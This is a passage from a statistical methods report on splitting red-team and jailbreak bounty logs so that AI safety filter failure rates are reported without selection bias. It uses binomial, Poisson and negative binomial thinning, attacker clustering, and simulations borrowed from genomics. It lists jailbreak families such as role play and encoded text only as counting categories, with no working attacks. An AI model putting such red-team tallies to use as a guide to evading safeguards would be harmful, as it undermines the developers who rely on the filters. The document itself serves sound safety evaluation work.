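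This rules out parts that add up to the outcome. They then rule out every other way of recombining the parts by showing that, for a class of distributions that includes the Bernoulli, any function that recovers the original from independent parts must be a sum of one term from each part, so the argument about sums still applies. Outcomes with more than two categories, such as "refused", "partly complied" and "fully complied", can't be thinned either.

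A developer can get around this by running each prompt several times. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the number of successes in ten runs is binomial with that prompt's own success rate, and the developer can assign five runs to each set. Extra runs add no information if the outcome never varies, as with a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text.

### Data fission, and what it costs

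If the parts can't be independent, the next best thing is to know exactly how they depend on each other. Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Data fission*, propose dividing an observation into two pieces that together determine it, where the distribution of the second piece given the first is known apart from the parameter of interest. For a single success or failure, their recipe is to flip the outcome at random:

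1. Choose a flip probability δ, for example 0.1.
2. With probability δ, change a success into a failure or a failure into a success. Use the resulting value, Z, for selection.
3. Use the true outcome, Y, for the report, but only through its distribution given Z.

The third step is necessary because Y and Z are closely related. If Z records a success, the probability that the attempt really succeeded is

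P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) = p(1 − δ) / [p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ]

and if Z records a failure, it is

P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) = pδ / [pδ + (1 − p)(1 − δ)]

With p = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and 2,000 attempts, about 90 of the 100 true successes keep their label, and about 190 of the 1,900 failures become false successes. The selection data therefore contain about 280 labeled successes, of which 32% are true. Among the other 1,720 attempts, 0.6% are true successes. The developer estimates p as the value that best fits both rates.

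Skipping the third step brings much of the bias back. Suppose ten independent filters each have a true rate of 5%, and the developer picks the one with the lowest flipped count and reports its plain share of true successes. The reported rate will average about 4.6%, which is better than 4.25% but still too low, because the flipped and true outcomes have a correlation of about 0.5.

Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, found the same mistake in a published example by Leiner and colleagues, who used fission for logistic regression (a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from explanatory variables). A red-teaming equivalent would be choosing which prompt features predict success and then reporting how strong their effects are. In 2,000 simulated datasets, each with 500 outcomes and 50 variables that had no effect, Leiner and colleagues' procedure failed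 to control the false positive rate because it treated the true outcomes as if they had not been used for selection.

Conditioning on Z shifts the log-odds of success by log((1 − δ)/δ), upwards if Z is a success and downwards if it is a failure. With δ = 0.1, the shift is about 2.2. Adding this known shift to the regression made the tests valid again. In a second simulation with three real effects, the 95% intervals contained the true values in 94% or 95% of the datasets in which the procedure had selected the variable.

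Fission doesn't lose any information about p. In the example, the flipped outcomes used for selection contain about 25% of the Fisher information, and about 75% remains for the report. But the split depends on p, which the developer doesn't know. If the true rate were 1%, the same flip probability would leave only about 7% for selection. With thinning, the developer sets the share directly.

Fission, whose two parts are dependent, is also never more efficient than an independent split. In the discussion of data fission, Neufeld and colleagues prove that if both methods give the selection part equal information, fission does no better on the test part, as measured by the expected inverse of the information. The loss is negligible for 2,000 attempts but can be large in small samples. Fission also rules out ordinary cross-validation because the two parts can't swap roles. Once the true outcome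 is known, the flipped value gives no further information about p.

For most red-team logs, splitting the attempts is simpler and at least as good. Leiner and colleagues see an advantage for fission when a few observations are unusually influential. If only four attempts in a log are in a particular language, a random half split puts all four in the same set about one time in eight, and the developer either can't select on that language or can't test it. With fission, all four attempts contribute to both steps.

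### Several filters replayed on the same attacks

When a developer replays one attack log through ten filters, the ten counts tend to rise and fall together, because a log full of strong attacks raises all of them. Thinning each count separately makes any one filter's selection and test counts independent, but one filter's selection count is still related to another filter's test count. The proof above doesn't address this dependence between filters.

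Let Xⱼ and Xₖ be the total counts for two filters, with selection counts Sⱼ and Sₖ and test counts Tⱼ and Tₖ. The two draws are separate, so once the totals are fixed they add no covariance. The expected value of Sⱼ given the totals is εXⱼ, and that of Tₖ is (1 − ε)Xₖ. Therefore

Cov(Sⱼ, Tₖ) = ε(1 − ε) Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ)

This is zero only if the totals are uncorrelated.

In the extreme case, the two filters are identical and let through exactly the same attacks, so both have the same total, X. With ε = 0.5, the correlation between one filter's selection count and the other's test count is 0.5. If X = 100, the two selection counts are separate draws with mean 50 and standard deviation 4.9. The lower count is about 47.25 on average, so the winner's test count is about 52.75 on average. The developer therefore reports an average of about 5.28% for a filter that fails 5% of the time. Reporting either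 filter's full count would have given 5% on average.

The error is upward because filter 1 wins when filter 2 has an unusually high selection count. Such a count suggests that the attacks in the log were strong, and strong attacks also raise filter 1's test count.

With more filters the error grows. The table gives the average reported rate for the best of ten filters, each with a true failure rate of 5% and 2,000 attempts, assuming normally distributed errors and an even split:

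| Correlation between the filters' counts | Full count used to choose and report | Each count thinned separately | Attempts split once for all filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 0.5 | 4.47% | 5.31% | 5.00% |
| 0.9 | 4.76% | 5.64% | 5.00% |
| 1 | 5.00% | 5.75% | 5.00% |

Based on Hu and Tang's estimates for rewritten instructions, a correlation of 0.5 is realistic. At that correlation, thinning each count separately replaces an understatement of 0.53 points with an overstatement of 0.31 points. If the filters are nearly identical, separate thinning is worse than not splitting the data.

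The error makes the chosen filter look worse than it is, which a developer might accept, but the size of the error depends on how alike the candidates are, so it distorts comparisons between reports. The error also changes direction when the analyst is looking for the most dangerous attack family, because the analyst then picks the family with the highest selection count, and that family's test rate comes out too low.

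Correlated counts can cause false positives in genetics, where researchers thin the counts of many genes measured in the same cells. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 observations of 50 correlated variables. The counts were negative binomial, which vary more than Poisson counts, and each variable was thinned separately. The selection parts were used to sort the observations into two clusters, and the test parts to check whether the clusters differed. There were no real clusters, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time. It did when the variables were uncorrelated and the thinning used the true overdispersion. The false positive rate rose with the correlation, even though the thinning still used the true value.

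They then repeated the exercise on real data, using the 500 most variable genes in 454 bone-marrow cells of a single type from one donor. Again there should have been no clusters. The false-positive rate was 100% when they clustered on all the genes together. It fell to 5% when they clustered and tested each gene separately, so that correlations between genes could have no effect.

These error rates don't carry over to safety filters, because picking the lowest of ten counts is much simpler than clustering cells by 500 genes, and the counts follow a different distribution. But the cause is the same in both cases, since thinning each variable separately makes its two parts independent but leaves one variable's selection part dependent on another's test part.

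The solution for a red-team log is to assign each attack to the selection set or the test set once, and to use that assignment for every filter. Each attack's row of ten verdicts then goes to one set. If different attacks are independent, the selection set is independent of the test set, however closely the verdicts within a row are related. Dharamshi and colleagues' result on sample splitting covers this case because it makes no assumption about the distribution of a single observation, which can be a row of related verdicts. For two identical filters, the selection counts are now always tied, so the developer picks one at random, and its test rate averages 5%.

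This isn't possible for someone who has only a total for each filter, because the totals don't reveal how many attacks got past both. A developer can fix this by publishing the number of attacks for each combination of verdicts. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 attacks get past each of two filters, and that 60 of them get past both. Then 40 get past only the first filter, 40 get past only the second and 1,860 get past neither. A reader can draw 1,000 balls from an urn of 2,000 balls in four colours, one for each combination, and will get on average 30, 20, 20 and 930. Neufeld and colleagues give this draw as an example of thinning for the multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two possible outcomes. The four selection counts are independent of the four test counts, and adding up the relevant ones gives each filter's count in each set.

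With ten filters there are 1,024 possible combinations, but 2,000 attacks will usually produce far fewer, since most attacks fail against every filter.

When attack families overlap, as in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, thinning their totals one at a time can put the same success in the selection set for one family and the test set for another. An analyst who has the log can avoid this by assigning each attempt, with all its tags, to one set.

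## Poisson thinning when only successes are counted

Binomial thinning requires the number of attempts, which some red-team records don't include. A bug-bounty programme, for example, pays for working jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), so participants seldom report failed attempts. The organisers may still know the exposure, meaning the total attacking effort in hours, queries or weeks. They can then report a rate, such as successes per 100 hours, and a developer can use Poisson thinning to split the successes.

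### When a Poisson model fits

A count of successes follows a Poisson distribution if the successes occur independently, one at a time, and their expected number doesn't vary by chance. At a constant rate of r successes per hour, the expected number over t hours is λ = rt. The rate can also change over time, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is Poisson. A total over quiet and busy weeks is therefore still Poisson, whereas the sum of binomial counts from groups with different success rates isn't binomial.

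The model can also describe a log that omits failed attempts. Mukherjee (2021), in *Some characterization results on classical and free Poisson thinning*, starts from the standard result that if the number of attempts is Poisson and each attempt has the same chance of success, the numbers of successes and failures are independent Poisson variables. The two counts can't be independent when the number of attempts is fixed.

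A programme's rules can make the Poisson model invalid. If the organisers stop after the tenth valid report, the count is always ten and only the time varies. If they pay for every small variation on a working jailbreak, successes arrive in bunches, so the organisers should count all variations of one jailbreak as a single success.

Exposure can be uncertain too. For the bounty programme in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the developers estimated 4,720 red-teaming hours from usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and checked the method against a survey of participants.

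### Tossing a coin for each success

1. Choose the split share ε.
2. Send each success to the selection set with probability ε, independently of the others.
3. Put the remaining successes in the test set.

Someone who has only the total x can draw the selection count S directly from a binomial distribution:

P(S = a | X = x) = C(x, a) εᵃ (1 − ε)ˣ⁻ᵃ

The test count is T = x − S. In R, rbinom(1, 24, 0.5) draws S for 24 successes and an even split. Unlike binomial thinning, this method works for any ε between 0 and 1, and for a count as small as one.

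Dividing the successes exactly in half can't replace the coin tosses. If a developer puts exactly 12 of 24 successes in each set, the test count equals the selection count, so the split doesn't reduce the winner's curse at all. With a complete log, a developer can put exactly half of the attempts in each set, because the number of successes in each set still varies.

As with binomial counts, a developer who replays each reported jailbreak through several filters should toss one coin per jailbreak and use the result for every filter.

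Poisson thinning has several names. Time-series statisticians call it "binomial thinning" because the draw is binomial, and genetics papers often call it count splitting. *INARMA Models for Count Random Fields* (2026) traces its use in time-series statistics to a 1979 paper by Steutel and van Harn, while *Thinning, Entropy and the Law of Thin Numbers* (2009) credits the operation to Rényi. This report names each method after the distribution of the count being divided, so Poisson thinning uses a binomial draw and binomial thinning uses a hypergeometric one. Because the names vary, it's safest to check which draw a paper or piece of code uses.

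### Why the parts are independent

The proof follows the same steps as the binomial one. If X is Poisson with mean λ, the probability that S = a and T = b is P(X = a + b) × P(S = a | X = a + b), or

[e^(−λ) λᵃ⁺ᵇ / (a + b)!] × [(a + b)! / (a! b!)] εᵃ (1 − ε)ᵇ

The term (a + b)! cancels. Since λ = ελ + (1 − ε)λ, the rest separates into

[e^(−ελ) (ελ)ᵃ / a!] × [e^(−(1−ε)λ) ((1 − ε)λ)ᵇ / b!]

These are the probabilities of a under a Poisson distribution with mean ελ and of b under one with mean (1 − ε)λ. The selection and test counts are therefore independent, and making the draw doesn't require knowing λ.

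Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, tested the method on 2,000 simulated datasets of gene counts, each with 200 cells, ten genes and no real differences between cells. They estimated a trend across the cells and then tested whether each gene followed it. Using the same counts for both steps produced far too many false positives, while using thinned counts gave the correct error rate.

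### From a test count to a rate

The test set contains a share 1 − ε of the expected successes, so the estimated rate is

r̂ = T / ((1 − ε)t)

Keeping each success with probability one half has the same effect on the count as observing the attackers for half the time, so nobody has to assign particular hours to the test set.

The 95% upper bound is u/((1 − ε)t), where u is the mean at which a Poisson count has a 5% chance of being T or lower. With no successes, e^(−u) = 0.05, so u is about 3, which gives the rule of three with exposure in place of attempts.

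| Successes in the test set | u |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 6.30 |
| 5 | 10.51 |
| 7 | 13.15 |
| 10 | 16.96 |
| 20 | 29.06 |

For other counts, the R command for the upper bound is `qchisq(0.95, 2*(T + 1))/2`. If there are no successes in 100 hours, the upper bound is 3 per 100 hours if the developer uses all the data, and 6 per 100 hours if it has used half for selection.

If the exposure is an estimate, the bound should also allow for its uncertainty. Dividing by 3,242 hours instead of 4,720 raises the rate by 46%. If the bound on the count and the lower limit on the hours each fail 5% of the time, the combined bound can fail up to 10% of the time. To guarantee 95% coverage, each would have to hold 97.5% of the time.

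Published counts of serious vulnerabilities can be very small. The table uses three of the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The older system checks inputs and outputs separately, the exchange classifier checks each output together with its input, and the two-stage system uses a classifier that needs little compute to select exchanges for a stronger one to check. The upper bounds are calculated here, assuming Poisson counts.

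| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 27.9 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 18.5 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older system's, but its upper bound is almost the same because red-teamers sent it fewer queries. Thinning can't make up for such small counts. If a developer split them in half and used one half to choose between the two newer systems, the developer would choose each about half the time.

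### Ranking attack families by successes per hour

Suppose that red-teamers attack one filter for 1,100 hours and record how long they spend on each attack family. The developer thins the successes with ε = 0.5 and gets the following counts:

| Attack family | Hours | Successes | Selection count | Selection rate per 100 hours | Test count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 400 | 24 | 11 | 5.5 | 13 |
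| Encoded text | 200 | 18 | 11 | 11.0 | 7 |
| Requests split into pieces | 250 | 20 | 9 | 7.2 | 11 |
| Translation | 150 | 6 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Invented reasoning | 100 | 10 | 5 | 10.0 | 5 |

Each selection rate is the family's selection count divided by half its hours. Encoded text has the highest rate, so the developer chooses it, then looks up its test count, which is 7. Half of its 200 hours is 100, so the reported rate is 7 successes per 100 hours, with an upper bound of 13.1.

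All 18 successes give a rate of 9 per 100 hours, but the developer can't report that as unbiased because it includes the 11 selection successes that made encoded text look worst. If the developer had used all the data to choose, it would have picked invented reasoning instead, at 10 per 100 hours.

Bounty programmes may have only the total hours, not the hours spent on each attack family. Dividing each family's successes by all 1,100 hours would put role play first, although it ranks fourth in successes per hour spent on it. The rate would still be valid, but it would measure how often the programme found a role-play success, which depends on both how popular the technique was and how well it worked.

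### Variance minus mean

The coin tosses can be applied to any count, whether or not it is Poisson. A short calculation gives the resulting covariance.

Once the total X is known, S has mean εX and variance ε(1 − ε)X, and T has mean (1 − ε)X. As in the binomial case, the covariance of S and T has a negative and a positive part. For a fixed total it is −ε(1 − ε)X, which averages −ε(1 − ε)E[X]. Variation in the total adds Cov(εX, (1 − ε)X) = ε(1 − ε)Var(X). The sum is

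Cov(S, T) = ε(1 − ε)(Var(X) − E[X])

For a Poisson count the variance equals the mean, so the covariance is zero. If the variance is smaller than the mean, the parts are negatively correlated, and if it is larger, they are positively correlated. With an even split, the correlation is

(Var(X) − E[X]) / (Var(X) + E[X])

In the programme that always stops at ten successes, the variance is zero and the correlation is −1.

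Zero covariance doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose a count is either 0 or 2, with equal probability. Its mean and variance are both 1, so the counts in the selection and test halves are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, because a selection count of 1 means the test count must be 1, and a selection count of 2 means it must be 0.

### Only Poisson counts give independent parts

Dividing a count by coin tosses gives independent parts only if the count is Poisson. P. A. P. Moran proved the main part of this theorem in 1952. According to *Another characteristic property of the Poisson distribution* (1970), he showed that, under a mild condition, two independent counts must both be Poisson if their split, given their total, is always binomial. Coin tosses always produce a binomial split, so independent parts must be Poisson, and so must their sum.

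Neufeld, Gao and colleagues cite a later version by Kimeldorf, Plachky and Sampson, *A simultaneous characterization of the Poisson and Bernoulli distributions*. They proved that independence requires both a Poisson count and that each event contribute either 0 or 1 to a part, without assuming the second condition.

Assunção and Ferrari, in *Detection of spatial pattern through independence of thinned processes*, give a short proof. Let sₐ be the probability that S = a, and t_b the probability that T = b. Assunção and Ferrari first show that independence makes every total possible. There are then two ways to express the probability of a total of b + 1, depending on whether the selection set gets 0 or 1 of the successes:

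s₀ t_(b+1) = P(X = b + 1) (1 − ε)ᵇ⁺¹

s₁ t_b = P(X = b + 1) (b + 1) ε (1 − ε)ᵇ

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the unknown distribution of X:

t_(b+1) / t_b = c / (b + 1), where c = s₁(1 − ε) / (s₀ε)

Since c doesn't depend on b, t_b must be proportional to cᵇ/b!, which is the Poisson distribution with mean c. The same argument applies to S, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is Poisson.

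Binomial thinning doesn't contradict the theorem, because it uses a different draw. The hypergeometric draw depends on n, while the coin tosses ignore it.

Assunção and Ferrari use the theorem to test whether points on a map are scattered at random. They split the points into two sets by coin toss and check whether the sets are independent. Their tests rejected randomness for clustered redwood seedlings and evenly spaced cells, but not for pine saplings.

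If a red-team programme has about the same exposure each week, it's simpler to compare the variance of the weekly success counts with their mean. This detects only large departures from a Poisson distribution. Over 12 weeks, the ratio of variance to mean will fall between about 0.35 and 2 in 95% of programmes whose counts are Poisson.

### Treating binomial counts as Poisson

Suppose that the successes come from n independent attempts, each with success probability p, but the developer ignores n and tosses a coin for each success. The variance of the total is np(1 − p) and its mean is np, so

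Cov(S, T) = −ε(1 − ε)np²

With an even split, the correlation is −p/(2 − p). It is about −0.026 at a 5% failure rate and −0.33 at 50%.

The correlation is negative because an attempt counted as a success in the selection set can't also be counted as one in the test set. Leiner and colleagues show that if the selection set has s successes, T is exactly binomial with n − s attempts and success probability (1 − ε)p / (1 − εp). A filter whose selection count is low by luck therefore has slightly more attempts left that could be successes in the test set, so its test count is slightly too high on average.

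The table shows the effect of picking the best of ten equally good filters. As before, each faces its own 2,000 attempts, errors are normally distributed and the split is even:

| True failure rate | Correlation of the two parts | Average reported rate, same count used twice | Average reported rate, Poisson thinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.005 | 0.66% | 1.00% |
| 5% | −0.026 | 4.25% | 5.03% |
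| 20% | −0.11 | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| 50% | −0.33 | 48.3% | 51.0% |

At a 5% failure rate, Poisson thinning removes an error of 0.75 points and introduces one of 0.03 points in the opposite direction. At a 50% failure rate, the new error is more than half as large as the one it replaces. As with correlated filters, the error changes direction when the developer chooses the most dangerous attack family.

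The approximation is harmless when successes are rare. At failure rates up to about 10%, Poisson thinning introduces less than a tenth of the error it removes. For the 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, the correlation would be about −0.00001. Success rates are often high when developers replay attacks that have already worked, but developers then know how many attacks they replayed, so they can use binomial thinning or split the log.

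For rare successes, clustering is the bigger problem because it makes the two parts positively correlated. *Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Neufeld, Popp and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by replacing the coin tosses with a different draw.

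## When a few attackers account for most successes

Binomial and Poisson thinning both assume that attempts succeed or fail independently. Red-team attempts rarely do, because an attacker who finds a trick that works will reuse it. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the successful attacks.

When outcomes cluster by attacker, the total number of successes varies more between repetitions than it would under a binomial or Poisson distribution. This overdispersion makes a reported failure rate less certain than it looks. It also leaves the two parts of a thinned count positively correlated, so splitting removes only part of the winner's curse.

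### How alike one attacker's attempts are

The intra-attacker correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same attacker. Suppose each attacker has a personal success rate P, which varies from attacker to attacker and averages p. Once P is fixed, the attacker's attempts are independent, so the only thing two attempts share is P, and their covariance is Var(P). Dividing by the variance of a single outcome gives

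ρ = Var(P) / (p(1 − p))

ρ is 0 if all attackers have the same success rate, and 1 if every attacker either always succeeds or always fails. With p = 5%, a ρ of 0.05 means attackers' success rates have a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, about as large as their average.

The variance of one attacker's count over n attempts is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

Var(X) = np(1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

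The factor in square brackets is the design effect. In the running example, with 50 attempts per attacker and ρ = 0.05, it is 3.45. The standard deviation of the total rises from 9.7 to 18.1, and the standard error of the observed rate from 0.49 to 0.91 percentage points. The 2,000 attempts give as much information about p as 580 independent ones. More attempts by the same people help little, because n attempts by one attacker are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent attempts, which can never exceed 1/ρ, or 20 in this example.

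Clustering reduces the upper bound's coverage even for a filter fixed in advance. The usual 95% bound falls below a true failure rate of 5% when the count of successful attacks is 83 or lower. With ρ = 0.05, this happens about 18% of the time, so the bound's coverage is about 82%.

A total can't reveal any of this, since 100 successes in 2,000 attempts look the same whatever ρ is. The developer needs the count for each attacker. If every attacker makes n attempts and s² is the variance of their counts, then

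ρ = (s² / (np(1 − p)) − 1) / (n − 1)

which is a rearrangement of the variance formula that *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) also gives. If the 40 attackers' counts have a variance of 8.2, the estimate of ρ is 0.05. But variances are hard to estimate from 40 people when a few have very high counts, and with a true ρ of 0.05 the estimate could easily come out at 0.02 or 0.08.

When attackers make different numbers of attempts, the design effect for the pooled rate is

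1 + (Σnᵢ² / Σnᵢ − 1)ρ

where nᵢ is the number of attempts by attacker i. The ratio Σnᵢ²/Σnᵢ is the average number of attempts by an attacker, weighted by attempts, so very active attackers dominate it. For a given number of attackers and attempts, it is smallest when everyone makes the same number.

### Two models of attackers who differ

If the number of attempts is known, the standard model is the beta-binomial. Each attacker's rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and the attacker's successes are then binomial. The probability of k successes in n attempts is

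P(X = k) = C(n, k) B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y), and Γ extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The average rate is p = α/(α + β), and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). *A new Bernstein-binomial model for fitting finite discrete data with over-dispersion* (2026) credits the idea of a random success probability to a 1948 paper by Skellam.

In the running example, p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.05 give α = 0.95 and β = 18.05. About 28% of attackers would fail in all 50 attempts, compared with 7.7% if every attacker had a 5% success rate. About one attacker in seven would have a success rate above 10%, and the most successful fifth of attackers would produce about half of the successes.

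Much smaller values of ρ can matter in a large dataset. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) fits the beta-binomial model to the number of girls in families. The fitted probability of a girl averages 0.484 and has a standard deviation of 0.054 between families, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.012. Even with ρ this small, the ordinary binomial fits the family counts badly, while the beta-binomial fits them well.

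If the number of attempts is unknown, the corresponding model is the negative binomial. An attacker's successes follow a Poisson distribution with mean μτ, where τ is a personal multiplier that averages 1 and comes from a gamma distribution. The count then has mean μ and variance

μ + μ²/κ

where κ is the dispersion parameter. (The name is a little misleading, because a larger κ means less overdispersion, and as κ grows the distribution approaches the Poisson.) The ratio of variance to mean is φ = 1 + μ/κ. Each attacker in the running example averages 2.5 successes with a variance of 8.2, so φ is about 3.3 and κ about 1.1.

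Both models assume that an attacker's success rate stays constant. But attackers learn, so neither model fits a log well when many successes quickly follow one discovery.

### What clustering does to binomial thinning

Suppose the developer thins each attacker's count separately with the hypergeometric draw, putting m of the attacker's n attempts in the selection set and n − m in the test set. This is equivalent to assigning the attempts at random. Each of the m(n − m) pairs with one attempt in each set has covariance ρp(1 − p), so

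Cov(S, T) = m(n − m)ρp(1 − p)

The selection count has variance mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ], and with an even split the test count has the same variance. The correlation between the two is therefore

mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 25 and ρ = 0.05, this is 1.25/2.2, or about 0.57.

The correlation between the halves stays the same as attackers are added, because attackers are independent and the covariance and variances all grow in proportion to their number. With 4,000 attackers, the observed rate would be ten times as precise, but the correlation would still be 0.57. More attempts per attacker would raise the correlation, to 0.93 at 500 attempts each.

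The result is almost the same if the developer thins only the total of 100 successes in 2,000 attempts. With a design effect D and an even split, the correlation is close to (D − 1)/(D + 1), which is 0.55 for D = 3.45. *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (2025) recommends the hypergeometric draw for checking estimators when only aggregated outcomes are available, but nobody can tell from aggregated outcomes whether they cluster.

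To see what the correlation does to a reported rate, suppose that ten filters each face 40 attackers of their own, and every filter has a true failure rate of 5%. Using each full count both to choose and to report gives an average reported rate of about 3.6%, lower than the 4.25% for independent attempts because clustered counts vary more. Thinning each attacker's count in half raises the average to about 4.1%, so it removes only about a third of the bias. The 95% upper bound from the test count covers the true rate about 60% of the time. (These figures again assume normally distributed errors.)

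If the developer replays one log through all ten filters and assigns each attempt to one set, the bias is smaller, because the filters share much of the noise. The remaining bias comes from attackers who do better against one filter than another, for example because one filter detects their favourite trick.

These calculations treat the 40 attackers as a sample from a larger pool. The next section discusses whether the developer should report a rate for that pool or only for these 40 people.

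### What clustering does to Poisson thinning

In terms of φ, the correlation that coin tosses leave between two equal halves is

(φ − 1) / (φ + 1)

| Variance divided by mean (φ) | Correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3.3 (running example) | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 11 | 0.83 |

With these coin tosses, the average reported rate for the best of the ten filters is about 4.2%, almost the same as with binomial thinning.

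In their 2022 paper on gene expression, Neufeld and colleagues also ran their trend test on counts drawn from a negative binomial distribution with a mean of 5, rather than a Poisson. The datasets were the same size as before and again contained no real differences. They generated 500 datasets for each of four κ values, 50, 10, 5 and 0.5, which make φ 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 11.

With φ = 1.1, the test came very close to the correct false positive rate. As φ increased, the results got worse and approached those from using the same counts twice. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that thinning will usually work better than using the data twice and will be no worse at very high overdispersion. That is somewhat reassuring for a developer who has only a total, but if the split removes hardly any bias, calling part of it an "independent test set" can still mislead readers.

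### Negative binomial thinning

Coin tosses fail here because they divide the successes too evenly. If a strong attacker raises the total, about half of the extra successes go to each set. Negative binomial thinning corrects this by making the coin itself random, so that the split is often lopsided. Neufeld and colleagues set out the method in their 2023 paper on negative binomial count splitting. For a count x with dispersion parameter κ and a split share ε:

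1. Draw a probability q from a beta distribution with parameters εκ and (1 − ε)κ. Its average is ε.
2. Send each success to the selection set with probability q, independently of the others.
3. Put the remaining successes in the test set.

The selection count, given the total, is therefore beta-binomial. In the running example, 40 similar attackers produce a total of 100, and κ = 40 × 1.1 = 44. The standard deviation of the selection count around 50 is 5 with ordinary coin tosses and about 9 with the random coin.

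The proof of independence works like those for the binomial and the Poisson. Write θ = κ/(κ + μ). The probability that S = a and T = b is the negative binomial probability of a total of a + b,

Γ(a + b + κ) / (Γ(κ) (a + b)!) × θ^κ (1 − θ)ᵃ⁺ᵇ

multiplied by the beta-binomial probability of the split,

(a + b)! / (a! b!) × Γ(a + εκ) Γ(b + (1 − ε)κ) Γ(κ) / (Γ(a + b + κ) Γ(εκ) Γ((1 − ε)κ))

The terms (a + b)!, Γ(κ) and Γ(a + b + κ) cancel. What remains is

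[Γ(a + εκ) / (Γ(εκ) a!) × θ^(εκ) (1 − θ)ᵃ] × [Γ(b + (1 − ε)κ) / (Γ((1 − ε)κ) b!) × θ^((1−ε)κ) (1 − θ)ᵇ]

S and T are independent negative binomial counts with means εμ and (1 − ε)μ and dispersion parameters εκ and (1 − ε)κ. The draw requires κ but not μ.

The developer can apply the method to the grand total only if the attackers come from the same pool and put in equal effort. Otherwise the total isn't negative binomial, but the developer can thin each attacker's count separately and add up the parts. With κ = 1.1 and an even split, the q drawn for a single attacker is below 10% or above 90% in nearly four cases out of ten, so nearly all of that attacker's successes tend to land in one set. The method therefore comes close to splitting by attacker, and the two halves of the grand total have the same distribution as totals from two separate groups of 20 attackers.

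### Simulations with mild and severe overdispersion

In the 2023 paper, Neufeld and colleagues compared four ways of choosing and checking the number of cell types in gene-expression data: using the same counts twice, Poisson thinning, negative binomial thinning with the true κ, and negative binomial thinning with κ estimated from the data. Each setting had 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 cells, 1,000 genes and one, three or five true cell types. The variance was about twice the mean ("mild" overdispersion) or about six times the mean ("severe"). In the running example, it is 3.3 times the mean, between the two.

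When the same counts were used twice, the error measure kept improving as cell types were added, whatever the true number of cell types was. Poisson thinning gave the lowest average error at the true number under mild overdispersion, but under severe overdispersion it behaved much like using the counts twice. Both versions of negative binomial thinning gave the lowest average error at the true number in every setting.

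A second experiment is closer to the filter problem because it tests a claim about data already used to make a choice. The simulation had 500 cells of two types and 40 genes, 38 of which didn't differ between the types. One part of the counts was used to sort the cells into two groups, and the other part was used to test each gene. Poisson thinning produced too many false positives among the 38 genes even under mild overdispersion, and more under severe overdispersion. Negative binomial thinning kept the false positive rate correct with either the true or the estimated κ.

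With the mild setting, φ = 2, the halves have a correlation of about 0.33. That was low enough to pick the right number of cell types in one experiment but too high for a valid test in the other. A developer who publishes an upper bound needs a correlation low enough for a valid test.

In data from 90,876 fetal kidney cells, Neufeld and colleagues found that Poisson thinning made the cell subtypes look slightly more reproducible than negative binomial thinning did. They attribute the difference to the dependence that Poisson thinning leaves between the halves.

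### When the dispersion parameter is wrong

In practice nobody knows κ. If the developer uses κ′ instead of the true value, the covariance between the parts is

Cov(S, T) = ε(1 − ε) (μ²/κ) [1 − (κ + 1)/(κ′ + 1)]

Neufeld and colleagues checked this formula by simulation. They drew 100,000 counts with a mean of 25 and κ = 8, and thinned them with 50 values of κ′ between a millionth and a million. The simulated correlations matched the formula and were zero only at κ′ = 8.

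The table applies the formula to the ten filters with 40 attackers each. It assumes an even split, normally distributed errors, and negative binomial totals, each with a mean of 100 and κ = 44.

| Value of κ′ | Correlation between the halves | Average reported rate for the best of ten filters |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true κ | −0.25 | 5.6% |
| The true κ | 0 | 5.0% |
| Twice the true κ | 0.21 | 4.6% |
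| Four times the true κ | 0.35 | 4.4% |
| Infinite (Poisson thinning) | 0.53 | 4.2% |

Underestimating κ makes the chosen filter look worse than it is, and overestimating κ makes it look better. An overestimate of up to twice the true κ removes at least half of the bias left by Poisson thinning. An underestimate of at least half the true κ replaces that bias with a smaller one in the opposite direction.

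The estimate of κ may be off by more than a factor of two. With 40 attackers and a κ of 1.1 per attacker, its standard error is nearly half of κ. Neufeld and colleagues had 500 or 1,000 cells per gene, which may be why their estimated values worked about as well as the true ones. *Inference conditional on selection* points out that even a good estimate of κ doesn't guarantee independence.

Estimating κ from mixed groups causes a more systematic error. Hivert and colleagues studied this in data that may contain several clusters, each with its own mean. Differences between clusters make the overall variance larger than the variance within any one cluster. In the paper's simulations with normally distributed data, splitting with the overall variance left the two parts negatively correlated within each cluster. When an analysis wrongly divided one true cluster in two, tests on the second part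 of the data found differences that didn't exist. Splitting each cluster with its own variance would avoid this, but the analyst doesn't know the clusters until after the analysis.

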